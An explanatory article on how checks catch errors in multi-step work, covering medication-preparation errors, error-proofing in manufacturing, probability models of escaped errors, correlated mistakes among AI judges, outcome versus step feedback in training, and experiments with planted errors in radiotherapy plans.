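# Catching errors in multi-step work done by people and AI systems

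## What a check on a work step is and what it needs in order to work

Much skilled work consists of steps, each with a result that someone could judge right or wrong before the next step begins. Nurses, assembly workers and pilots work this way, and so do AI systems that solve a mathematical problem or write software in many stages. An error in one step often causes harm only later, after other steps have used its result.

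A check compares the work with a standard and can stop the work or flag a problem. A person, a device or an AI system can carry it out. An in-process check happens during the work, while an end check examines only the finished result. An escape is an error that gets past every check and reaches the patient, the customer or the next user.

### An injection in five steps

A nurse in an emergency department prepares an injection. She reads the order (50 mg of ketamine, an anaesthetic), picks the vial, draws the dose, labels the syringe and gives the drug. Suppose that at step two she picks the neighbouring vial by mistake. It holds rocuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles but leaves the patient conscious. Both drugs are clear liquids, and this department stocks both at 10 mg per millilitre. She draws 5 ml, the right volume for the order, and writes "ketamine 50 mg" on the label, because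 the order calls for ketamine and she believes she has drawn it. By the end of step four, the syringe holds the right volume of clear liquid under a label that matches the order, and the only object that could show the error is the vial, which is now in the bin.

*Impact of drug and equipment preparation on pre-hospital emergency Anaesthesia*, a study of crews who anaesthetise patients outside hospital, describes a real case very close to this one, in which someone had labelled a syringe of rocuronium as ketamine. The crews normally put rocuronium in a 10 ml syringe and ketamine in a 20 ml one. This time the rocuronium was in a 20 ml syringe, so the size also matched the wrong label.

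The same wrong injection can also come from an error at step five, when a nurse picks up the wrong one of two correctly labelled syringes. *A retrospective analysis of peri-operative medication errors from a low-middle income country* separates these two errors. The distinction matters for checking because reading the label catches a swapped syringe but not one filled from the wrong vial.

### Slips and mistakes

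The nurse who takes the wrong vial has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, which psychologists call a slip. The psychologist Donald Norman used the word "mistake" in a narrow sense to mean a wrong plan, even if the person carries it out perfectly. A nurse who believes that a child should get the adult dose will give the child too much even after doing every step correctly.

*What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* includes nurses' own accounts of both slips and faulty plans. In one slip, a busy nurse gave co-codamol (codeine with paracetamol) to a man whose prescription had just changed to plain codeine. She had seen the word "codeine", but he had been on co-codamol since he arrived. Another nurse, newly qualified, started from a faulty plan because she had misunderstood how to space "when required" doses over 24 hours.

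A person who makes a slip can often see it herself, because what happened differs from what she meant to do. Chase and Stewart (1995), in *Mistake-Proofing*, a handbook for managers, say that people catch their own slips in routine work reasonably well. Wrong decisions are harder to catch, because the person has to know the correct outcome and be able to see the actual one. They advise having somebody else check decisions, since a second person looks at them afresh. The psychologist James Reason, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, adds that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and that even afterwards people may disagree over whether there was one.

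### Inspection, error-proofing and stopping the line

Much of the theory of checking steps comes from manufacturing. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer associated with Toyota, distinguished three kinds of inspection, which Grout and Downs describe in *A Brief Tutorial*. Judgment inspection separates defective goods from acceptable ones. Shingo thought it was a poor way to manage quality because the defect already exists by then. Informative inspection uses the results to correct the process so that later items come out right. Workers may check their own output or what they receive from the previous station. Source inspection checks the conditions for good work before the work begins.

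In the injection example, a pharmacist is sorting when he tests filled syringes and throws out the bad ones. If the nurse learns within the hour that her syringe held rocuronium, finds the two vials side by side on the shelf, and moves them apart, the inspection has informed the process. A scanner inspects at the source if it compares the vial's barcode with the order before she fills the syringe.

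Shingo also wanted workers to inspect every item instead of a sample. Chase and Stewart explain that a sample may show roughly how many of the last 2,000 items were bad, but not whether the item now in the worker's hands is. A factory can afford to inspect every item only if each inspection costs almost nothing, and error-proofing (in Japanese, poka-yoke) is meant to make inspection that inexpensive. An error-proofing device either makes an error impossible or reveals it immediately.

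Some devices stop the work. Grout and Downs retell a case from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts to sheet-metal panels. The nuts fed in underneath the panel, out of the operator's sight, and when the feed jammed, the machine went through its cycle anyway. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car body was complete and a worker found no nut for a bolt to go into. Engineers then ran an insulated wire through the welding electrode so that current could flow only through a nut, and the machine stayed idle if there wasn't one.

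Other devices only warn the worker of a mistake. Workers assembling a product with two push buttons had to put a spring under each button, and sometimes forgot one. In Shingo's version, the worker first counts two springs into a small dish. A spring left in the dish at the end means that one is missing from the product. But nothing stops a worker who doesn't look at the dish. Baudin (2014) also objects that counting out the springs is an extra step, which a new or hurried operator will skip. He prefers devices that add no work, such as a printer slot that accepts only the right ink cartridge, because nobody has a reason to bypass them.

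*What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the opening chapter of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) handbook *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes*, ranks devices similarly. Designs that physically force the correct action come first, then shutdowns, then warnings and other signals, because the stronger devices depend less on the user's attention and discretion. Some devices combine a warning with a shutdown. A later chapter describes parts bins where a light is on above each bin needed for an order. An alarm sounds if the worker reaches into a wrong bin, and the packing operation will not run until all the lights are off.

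These devices can block a wrong action only if the designer knows the right action well beforehand, so error-proofing suits slips better than mistakes. A footnote in the opening chapter suggests that "slip-proofing" might have been a better English name.

Toyota relies on workers to catch problems that no device anticipates. Under the principle of jidoka, which Toyota translates loosely as "automation with a human touch", a machine that detects something abnormal stops itself, and a worker who notices something abnormal pulls a cord to stop the line. Toyota UK's *Andon* says that every worker may do this. According to the company's 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the cord immediately lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard to call the supervisor, while the line runs on to the next fixed position and stops there. The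 alert therefore goes to a specific person who is responsible for responding.

### Four conditions

A check can fail in several ways, and most of them have little to do with how carefully the checker works. Four conditions have to hold:

1. Sign: the error leaves a sign in what the check reads.
2. Timing: the check takes place when the sign is there and the error is still reversible.
3. Standard: the standard that the check applies is right.
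4. Response: someone acts on the flag.

Hospital pharmacies provide a clear example of a check in which an error leaves no sign for the checker to see. A preparer injects a drug into an infusion bag, then pulls the plunger of the empty syringe back to the volume she believes she added, and sets the syringe next to the drug's container for the checker. *Syringe Pull-Back Method of Verifying IV Admixtures Is Unreliable* (2013) criticizes this practice. If the preparer added 8 ml but believes she added 5, she will pull back to 5, and the checker will see nothing wrong. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a facility that dropped the method and now scans barcodes before mixing and photographs the ingredients. Rita Jew, president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety body, thinks photographs may not be enough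 either. Becker's Hospital Review's *Pictures don’t cut it for medication safety* reports her view and an estimate that 1% to 10% of American hospitals still use pull-back.

A sign of an error may be gone by the time someone checks. A colleague checking the nurse's work at step three can read the vial, but after step four it is too late to do so, and after step five the colleague can only start a rescue. Chase and Stewart advise placing inspections before any costly operation, before the point of no return and wherever responsibility changes hands. They cite a rule of thumb from the telephone company AT&T that a problem taking one hour to fix on the spot takes ten further down the line and a hundred once it reaches a customer. Designers can also delay the point of no return. A computer that puts deleted files in a recycling bin, for example, lets people undo a mistaken deletion they notice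 later.

People can easily overlook the standard because a check with a wrong standard still runs smoothly. If a doctor orders ten times the proper dose, a nurse who compares the syringe with the order will find that they match. Chase and Stewart see only two ways to check a decision. One is to know the right answer in advance, which people often don't. The other is to compare the result with the desired outcome, though that may come too late.

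A device's shape can also serve as the standard for a check, but the check can fail if part of the device breaks. An AHRQ handbook describes two women who died in January 2002 during the same routine heart procedure in the same room, after staff plugged an oxygen regulator into a nitrous oxide outlet. Index pins on the regulator should have made that impossible, but one had broken off. The handbook speculates that people had put up with an obstructed view of the outlet because they relied on the pins.

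A check also needs someone to respond to it, and a warning lets the user carry on. Hamilton, who writes on error-proofing as president of the training organisation GBMP, sees many factories where a device traps defects but nobody follows up. The defects pile up, nobody tells the production line, and workers grow cynical. Shingo argued that his methods brought faster correction than statistical sampling did. Grout and Downs agree that the feedback is faster but doubt that correction is, because the method does not make managers and workers willing to act. People must also be able to understand a flag. AHRQ gives the example of a 1997 toy for casting small metal charms, which had so many safety locks that children could not work out why it had stopped.

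### Measuring a check

A check's sensitivity is the share of errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct steps that it does not flag. The observable share is the share of errors that leave any sign in what the check reads.

Some invented numbers show how the three fit together. Nurses prepare 1,000 syringes, of which 20 are wrong. A second nurse compares each finished syringe with the order, looking at the label and the volume. In 12 of the wrong syringes the label or the volume disagrees with the order; in the other 8 the wrong drug sits under the right label. The observable share is 12 out of 20, or 60%. She spots 9 of the 12, so her sensitivity is 9 out of 20, or 45%. She also queries 49 of the 980 correct syringes, which gives a specificity of 95%. Leaving aside flags that hit a hidden error by luck,

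sensitivity = observable share × share of visible errors flagged = 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Better training or more time could raise the 0.75 towards 1, but neither could raise sensitivity above 60%. To get above 60%, she would have to read something else, such as the empty vial, if the first nurse kept it beside the syringe.

Even with a specificity of 95%, 49 of her 58 flags are false because correct syringes far outnumber wrong ones. False flags affect the response condition. AHRQ warns that checking every item instead of a sample multiplies false alarms even when their rate stays the same, possibly beyond what staff can investigate.

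What the second nurse knows when she begins also makes a difference. In an independent check, she reads the order and works out the drug and volume without seeing the first person's answer, then compares her result with the syringe. In a primed check, she has already heard or seen the answer. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* gives a typical case, in which a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The danger is confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* counts a check as primed if the two people work together or one suggests what the other should find.

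Even an independent checker may repeat some errors. ISMP distinguishes errors that come from one person's thinking, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely make the same miscalculation, but she sees the same confusing label and may well misread it too.

### AI as doer and as checker

An AI system can do a step in such work or check one. It might calculate the dose for the nurse to check. It might also watch through a camera as she picks up the vial, or read a clinician's notes and warn of a doubtful decision. In either role, it creates a new risk for the person working with it. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

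AI can also do both jobs, with one model writing out a solution and a second model, called a verifier, judging it. A process reward model is a verifier trained to score every step. In training, developers can give feedback on each step (process supervision) instead of only on the final answer (outcome supervision). A verifier that reads the first model's steps has seen its answer, so its check is primed, as defined above. A model that solves the problem afresh and then compares results makes an independent check. But if it is a copy of the first model, both may go wrong in the same place, as two nurses can with the same confusing label.

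## Theory: how errors accumulate and what adding checks can achieve

Suppose that a job has n steps and that each goes wrong with probability p, however the others went. All n steps come out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error and errors are independent, a 20-step job has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a 100-step job has a 63% chance. To reduce the chance for a 20-step job to 1% through careful work alone, the worker would have to make no more than about one error in 2,000 steps.

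Errors tend to clump, because a tired worker or a wrong drawing can spoil several steps of the same job. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but all the errors fall in one job out of ten, where the rate is 10%. Then only about 9% of jobs contain an error, and those jobs average more than two errors each. The formula therefore overstates the share of jobs with errors when errors clump.

If every step gets a check with sensitivity s, and someone correctly fixes whatever it flags, a step stays wrong only when the worker makes an error and the check misses it. This happens with probability p × (1 − s). With p = 1% and s = 80%, that is 0.2% per step, and the chance that at least one error remains after 20 steps falls from 18% to about 4%.

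An end check that found 80% of errors would give the same 4% but require more rework. If an error at step 5 is found only after step 20, the worker may have to redo 16 steps instead of one.

### The floor under any number of checks

The 4% rests on the assumption that every error leaves a sign. Write o for the observable share and k for the chance that a checker misses an error she could have seen. An error escapes c independent checks if it left no sign, or if it left one and every checker missed it:

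share of errors that escape = (1 − o) + o × kᶜ.

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error, 10% of errors leave no sign in the material being checked, and each checker misses 20% of the rest. One check then misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28% of errors, so a 20-step job has a 5.5% chance of containing at least one undetected error. Two independent checks reduce that chance to 2.7%, and three reduce it to 2.1%. More checks of the same material can't reduce it below about 2%, because they can't catch the errors that leave no sign there.

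Hidden errors make up about a third of what escapes one check and about three quarters of what escapes two. So whether it is better to add a checker or give the existing ones new evidence depends on how many checkers there already are. Suppose photographs of the vials would cut the share of all errors that are hidden from 10% to 2%. With one checker, the photographs would lower the chance of an escape from 5.5% to 4.2%, while a second checker would lower it to 2.7%. With two checkers, the photographs would lower it from 2.7% to 1.2%, while a third checker would lower it only to 2.1%.

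### When two checkers miss the same error

All these figures assume that the second checker is as likely to notice an error the first one missed as any other error. Analysts of nuclear power plants have a standard way of relaxing this assumption. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (the NRC), define five levels of dependence between two tasks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reprint the five equations from the final edition of 1983 and show that they all have one form. If k is the second person's chance of failing when she works independently, her chance of failing after the first person has failed is

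k + a × (1 − k),

where the weight a is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The table applies this to a second checker who alone would miss 20% of visible errors. The last column keeps the 10% of errors that leave no sign.

| Dependence | Handbook formula | Second checker misses, if the first did | Both miss a visible error | Chance of an escape in 20 steps |
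|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 4% | 2.7% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 60% | 12% | 4.1% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | 5.5% |

The weights are a matter of judgement. Swain and Guttmann had earlier spaced the levels evenly, with low dependence a quarter of the way from zero to complete, but dropped that scheme because it put low dependence too far from zero. They called the replacement values interim, but Yang and Park point out that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

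Yang and Park also made first estimates of the weight, using data on students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, a ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two double failures in at most 16 runs, and every pair in the list had failed together at least once. Each pair consisted of successive actions by the same operator, so we can learn little from these estimates about a second person who checks the first.

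An older experiment that Swain and Guttmann cite comes closer. Experienced inspectors from an electronics plant found 45% of defects at the first inspection and about 15% more at each of the next two. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. If these are percentages of all defects, the second inspection found 15 of the remaining 55, or 27%, whereas an independent one would have found 45%. That makes a about 0.39, between moderate and high dependence. Defects that were hidden from every inspection would also explain why the later ones found essentially nothing.

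The inspectors knew that they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks to catch less in a power plant. They advise analysts to assume that a second checker misses half of what the first one missed, and that a third catches nothing more. They estimate that the first checker misses 10% of errors in routine checking with written materials and 20% without them. They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience in weapons production and from factory inspectors, who caught 30% to 90% of defects. Radiotherapy clinics have since measured how much a series of checks catches, as a later section describes.

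Two checkers can be dependent even if they never communicate, as when both misread the same confusing label. Suppose each checker misses 5% of the easier half of the visible errors and 35% of the harder half, or 20% overall. Both then miss 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 6.25% of the errors, so the second misses 31% of what the first missed, as under moderate dependence.

NRC guidance on SPAR-H, a method that borrows the handbook's five levels of dependence, focuses on how people influence each other. Under the guidance, an analyst should assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third or fourth. This rule applies only when the checker looks over the operator's shoulder and their relationship affects the check, for example because they trust each other and use no form. The guidance attributes dependence to a shared misunderstanding of the situation,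 and says new information can end the dependence.

An error can also make a later success more likely, which Herberger and Boring (2016) call negative dependence in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. Swain and Guttmann do not use the term, but they give an example in which a checker may take extra care because the operator is a novice. The five equations cannot represent negative dependence because *a* never falls below zero.

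A check can reduce errors overall even if the worker takes less care because they expect it. If a check lets 28% of errors through, the worker would have to make more than three and a half times as many errors before the check did net harm. Swain and Guttmann call the objection that workers who expect a check will take less care a misconception, and they knew of no case in their field where this effect outweighed the benefit of the check.

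### How far AI models share their errors

The same formula applies to AI checkers. When two checkers have equal miss rates, the weight a is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Measured correlations between models can therefore be used in the formula directly.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same 1,000 items, about the same as for the electronics inspectors. At that correlation, a second AI judge that misses 20% of all errors would miss 51% of the errors the first judge missed. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models saw a contradiction where there was none.

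The two votes in the title are an effective number: how many independent judges would give as much evidence as the whole panel. For m judges with an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As m grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. Even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones, so shared errors impose a ceiling of their own, separate from the floor that hidden errors create.

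*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap. Its ten judges, all models with downloadable weights, were worth 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In 68 panels drawn from these judges, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. At those correlations, the second judge in the example would miss between 30% and 42% of what the first one missed.

Choosing a checker from a different company only partly avoids shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when their companies and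 designs differed. If a checker solves the problem itself and compares answers, a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. For this reason, when Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's low score to correlated errors. Weak models probably lowered the score too, but they could hardly explain it alone, because 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would score about 98% by majority vote.

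Some of this overlap may come from doubtful labels in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on 84 items that one AI judge had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. One explanation the paper considers is that the wording of the marking criterion points clearly to one answer on these items, while the official label gives another.

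The highest error correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation in any group. Using 0.77 in the formula would be a mistake when the task is checking a drug dose or a line of code.

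*JuryProbe* (2026) studies several AI judges that work without reference material and all accept the same falsified fact, which is the case closest to two checkers missing one error. It estimates when a panel is at risk of this and sends those acceptances to be checked against evidence. This gives the checker new material to examine, as the photographs of the vials did.

### False alarms and where to set the limit

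In the syringe example, most flags were false because errors were rare. The same happens with errors in 1% of steps and a check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 10,000 steps, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 15% of its flags are real. In general,

share of flags that are real = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

If 10% of steps were wrong, two thirds of the steps flagged by the same check would be real errors. If only 1% were wrong, the check would need a specificity of 99.1% for half of its flags to be real errors.

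The false-alarm rate over a whole job may matter more to the person doing the work. At 95% specificity, an error-free 20-step job still has a 64% chance of at least one flag. Suppose we add a second, independent check of the same quality. If either check can stop the work, together they catch 99% of errors, but they interrupt 87% of error-free jobs, and only 9% of the steps they flag are wrong. If the work stops only when both checks flag the same step, about 77% of the stops are justified, but sensitivity falls to 81%.

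Clinical laboratories face the same choice when they set their control limits. A laboratory runs control samples alongside each batch of patients' specimens and rejects the batch if the controls read too far from their known values. Westgard (1988), in *Design of Cost-Effective QC Procedures for Clinical Chemistry Assays*, describes the quality of the results with the equation

defect rate = f × (1 − Ped),

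where f is the frequency of errors and Ped is the probability that the controls detect one. This is p × (1 − s) again, with batches in place of steps. A second equation calculates output by subtracting what the laboratory loses to calibration, control samples and repeat work, including repeats after false rejections.

Narrow limits catch more errors but also reject more good batches. With two controls per batch and normally distributed readings, limits of two standard deviations reject about 9% of good batches by chance, and limits of three reject about 0.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that the narrow limits catch 90% of bad batches and the wide ones 60%. If 1% of batches are bad, switching from wide to narrow limits cuts undetected bad batches from 0.4% to 0.1% of all batches, but the laboratory then needlessly repeats almost 9% of its batches. If 20% are bad, the switch cuts undetected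 bad batches from 8% to 2%, and the laboratory needlessly repeats about 7%. The reduction is twenty times as large in the second case, with a similar number of needless repeats.

Westgard therefore recommends a low rate of false rejection for stable processes and a high rate of error detection for unstable ones. A laboratory can also use a strict test when it starts up in the morning and a lenient one once the process is running smoothly. In his example, when 10% of runs had errors, doubling the controls from two to four improved both quality and output, because missed errors also lead to repeat work. When 1% of runs had errors, two controls gave higher output than four.

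### Learning from outcomes or from steps

Developers can also use judgements of past work to train an AI system to make fewer errors. They can score each step (process supervision) or give the whole job a single score (outcome supervision). Step scores seem more informative, because a poor total does not show which step went wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, for a system that learns from a fixed set of recorded jobs, the advantage of step scores is much smaller than researchers had generally supposed.

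In this setting, a policy (a rule for choosing the next action) has produced N recorded jobs of H steps each. Every step earns a score, but the learner is given only the total for each job. It fits a rule for scoring single steps so that the sums match the recorded totals, then learns from these estimated scores as if they were the actual ones. Similarly, a person with enough shopping receipts that listed the items but only the total price could work out the price of each item, provided that the baskets differed enough.

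The theorem limits how wrong the estimated scores can be about a new policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the new policy's estimated and true average total is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N),

where M is the number of scoring functions the learner considers. C measures how well the recorded jobs cover what the new policy does. For each situation and action, divide how often the new policy arrives there and takes that action by how often the old policy did; C is the largest of these ratios. The data-coverage assumption is that C is not too large.

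Jia and colleagues showed that coverage of individual steps, which C measures, is enough for outcome feedback. Researchers had expected outcome feedback to need coverage of whole jobs, which is much more demanding. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, the new policy always takes the first, and earlier choices do not affect later situations. At each step, the new policy takes the first action twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But it takes the first action at all 20 steps 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often.

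Errors in the estimated step scores might cancel, with one step too high and another too low, so that the totals still match. This is less likely when many recorded jobs pass through the same situation, because different beginnings then combine with different endings, and a large error in some of the beginnings would keep some of the totals from matching.

Under the theorem, outcome feedback needs more examples than step feedback by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, H. This is evidence against the view that step feedback is inherently more informative for learning, and Jia and colleagues infer that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. The factor can still be large. For a fixed accuracy, the bound grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps raises the bound on the number of examples eightfold.

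The coverage assumption is also hard to meet for language models. When a model writes a solution, its situation at each word is everything it has written so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing one training method, that step-level coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole sequences. In the example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem would still hold, but its bound would be too loose to be very useful. Learning from step scores depends on the same coverage, so this problem alone is not a reason to prefer step feedback.

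A second assumption is that the outcome equals the sum of the step scores, but many real outcomes are only pass or fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analyses jobs that an evaluator judges in m segments. If each segment receives a summed score, using more segments hardly speeds up learning. If each receives only a pass or fail, the bounds on how long learning takes depend on exp(H × r / 2m), where H is the number of steps and r is the highest possible score for a step. For 20 steps and r = 1, that term is about 22,000 with one verdict on the whole job and about 7 with five segments.

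The result also changes when the learner has to gather its own examples by trial and error. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that learns efficiently from outcomes in a broad class of problems. But it also gives a two-step problem in which the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the score. With feedback on each step, it grows only with the square of that number.

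*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a condition for AI systems that judge work. A model that learns to predict outcomes accurately must also learn about the steps if their correctness largely determines the outcome. It need not learn about them if the link is loose, for example because faulty reasoning often leads to the right answer. Together, these results mean that step feedback may have an advantage where outcomes are pass or fail, where the learner must explore, or where bad steps often lead to good outcomes. A later section covers training experiments that test how much difference step feedback makes in practice.

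The theorem is about a policy's average score after training, so it doesn't help with catching an error while the work is under way. Even a good policy makes errors on particular jobs. If training cut the error rate from 1% of steps to 0.1%, a 200-step job would still have an 18% chance of containing an error, the same as a 20-step job before the training. Stopping the job when an error occurs still requires a check that can catch it in time.

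## Experiments in which people look for planted errors

The formulas in the last section need a value for sensitivity. Records of ordinary work can't supply it, because they contain only the errors that somebody eventually found. An experimenter who plants errors knows where each one is and can count the misses. She can measure specificity too if she counts the flags on correct work.

Detection rates in these experiments may be higher than in everyday checking, because people who know they are in an experiment may look harder than usual. The rates also cover only the kinds of errors that researchers thought to plant.

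### Wrong inputs to an automated planner

A radiotherapy plan sets out where the beams will go and how much radiation each part of the body will receive. A medical physicist reviews it before treatment. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this review catches wrong values that a user typed into automated planning software. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. The user enters the dose, the areas to treat and the margins, and the software outlines the organs and produces the plan.

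Court and colleagues generated radiotherapy plans for 20 patients with prostate cancer and entered wrong values for five of them. Three of the five plans had the wrong margin, which is the strip of tissue around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. Their margin was 3 mm all round, but the protocol required 6 mm around the prostate (4 mm at the back) and 5 mm around the lymph nodes. A fourth plan had a prescription of 66 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of 60, and the fifth had both errors.

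A narrow margin is hard to see in the finished plan because the software plans the dose for whatever target it is given. The faulty plans all met their dose objectives for that target. For the target in the protocol, however, the median dose covering 98% of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57.

Five physicists, with three months to ten years of experience, each reviewed all the plans alone. They had the protocol but not the form on which the user had entered the values, because Court and colleagues assumed that reviewers often don't look at that form. Nobody told them the study was about margins. Half the patients had unusual anatomy, which gave the reviewers other things to find.

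Four of the five physicists caught wrong prescriptions in the first ten plans, and three of the five did in the second ten. None flagged a correct prescription. The paper reports a detection rate of 80%, which does not clearly follow from these tallies. Its list of cases shows one wrong prescription in each batch, which would make the rate 7 out of 10, but its text counts two in the second batch.

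The results for margins were very different. The numbers of false flags in the table are calculated from the specificities in the paper. The last column shows the chance of catching all four wrong margins by flagging plans at random, at the same rate as that physicist flagged correct ones.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged | Specificity | Chance of catching all four at random |
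|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% | 59% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% | 22% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% | 2% |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 100% | 0% |

Physicist A's perfect sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that A could tell a wrong margin from a right one. Together, A, B and C flagged margins 43 times, 12 of them correctly. Physicists D and E never commented on a margin.

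A reviewer can compare a prescription with the protocol by reading two numbers, but has to measure a margin in three dimensions. Two of the physicists measured by hand with the on-screen tool, which was difficult partly because some of the structures are small. The third recreated the margins in the hospital's own planning system, which caused false alarms because different software packages draw the same margin slightly differently. Court and colleagues consider agreement to within a millimetre a reasonable expectation, but at the back of the prostate the right and wrong margins differ by only a millimetre.

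They tried two aids. In the second batch, they included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the name of each target outline. Physicists D and E still missed every wrong margin, and the others still flagged many correct ones. Court and colleagues suggest that the reviewers paid little attention to the names because they did not expect to find margins there. The researchers had not pointed out the labels because that would have revealed which errors to look for. Two of the three physicists who checked margins had fewer false alarms in this batch, but that could easily be chance, since each batch had only eight correct margins and the patients were different.

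For the second aid, the physicists reviewed the first ten plans again with a reference outline 5 mm outside the prostate or other target. Specificity did not improve. The hospital's system had drawn this outline, so it differed slightly from the planner's own outlines. It also didn't match the protocol, under which a correct prostate margin would lie 1 mm outside the reference in most directions and 1 mm inside it at the back. A wrong margin would lie 2 mm inside all round. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them in this round, after the subject had come up.

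In a discussion afterwards, the participants ranked other remedies by how well they expected them to work. They put default margins for each hospital first, because a user who accepts the default has nothing to mistype. Next came an alert that appears when someone changes a default and warns that later reviewers rarely catch margin errors. That person still knows which value she meant to enter and can correct it immediately. Checklists, automatic verification, training and warnings in the user guide followed, in that order. The ranking is close to AHRQ's ranking of error-proofing devices, but the experiment tested none of these remedies. The developers are adding the defaults and the alert to the planner.

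All five reviewers came from one hospital, so the specificities are rough estimates. Court and colleagues argue that adding reviewers probably wouldn't change the conclusion that hospitals can't rely on this review to catch wrong margins.

### Some errors are much easier to catch than others

Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, tested the same kind of review with a wider range of errors. They chose the 17 errors that scored highest for frequency and severity in two collections of incident reports, and hid them in six mock treatment charts. Eight physicists took part, and at least six reviewed each chart. Together they had 113 chances to catch an error and did so in 67% of them (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). There were only 17 different errors, though later papers sometimes describe the result as 67%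 of 113 errors.

Detection rates varied widely between errors. The physicists noticed a planned dose that differed from the prescribed dose 92% of the time. They caught a wrong isocentre, the point where the beams meet, 93% of the time when it showed in the X-ray-like image used for positioning the patient, but only 38% of the time when it was in the planning system. Nobody noticed that a plan used the wrong CT scan. The confidence interval for that error, 0% to 39%, corresponds to six reviews, so the true rate may be well above zero. Even so, a second physicist would probably add little for an error this hard to catch, as in the earlier example of two checkers who struggle with the same errors.

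### A checklist and a clearer form

Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, tried to raise detection by telling reviewers what to look for. Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, five of which contained an error, and found 27 of the 40 errors (68%). After a two-week break, they reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). The largest reported gain was for plans scaled to the wrong dose, where detection rose from 25% to 75%. However, everybody used the checklist in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the software and its reports.

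Most of the physicists found 90 items too many, so Nealon and colleagues cut the checklist to 18 and tested it on trainees randomly assigned to work with or without it. Eight trainees without the checklist found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and six trainees with it found 21 of 30 (70%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The groups were unequal because some trainees assigned to the checklist dropped out, and if the less diligent ones left, that alone would have raised the checklist group's score.

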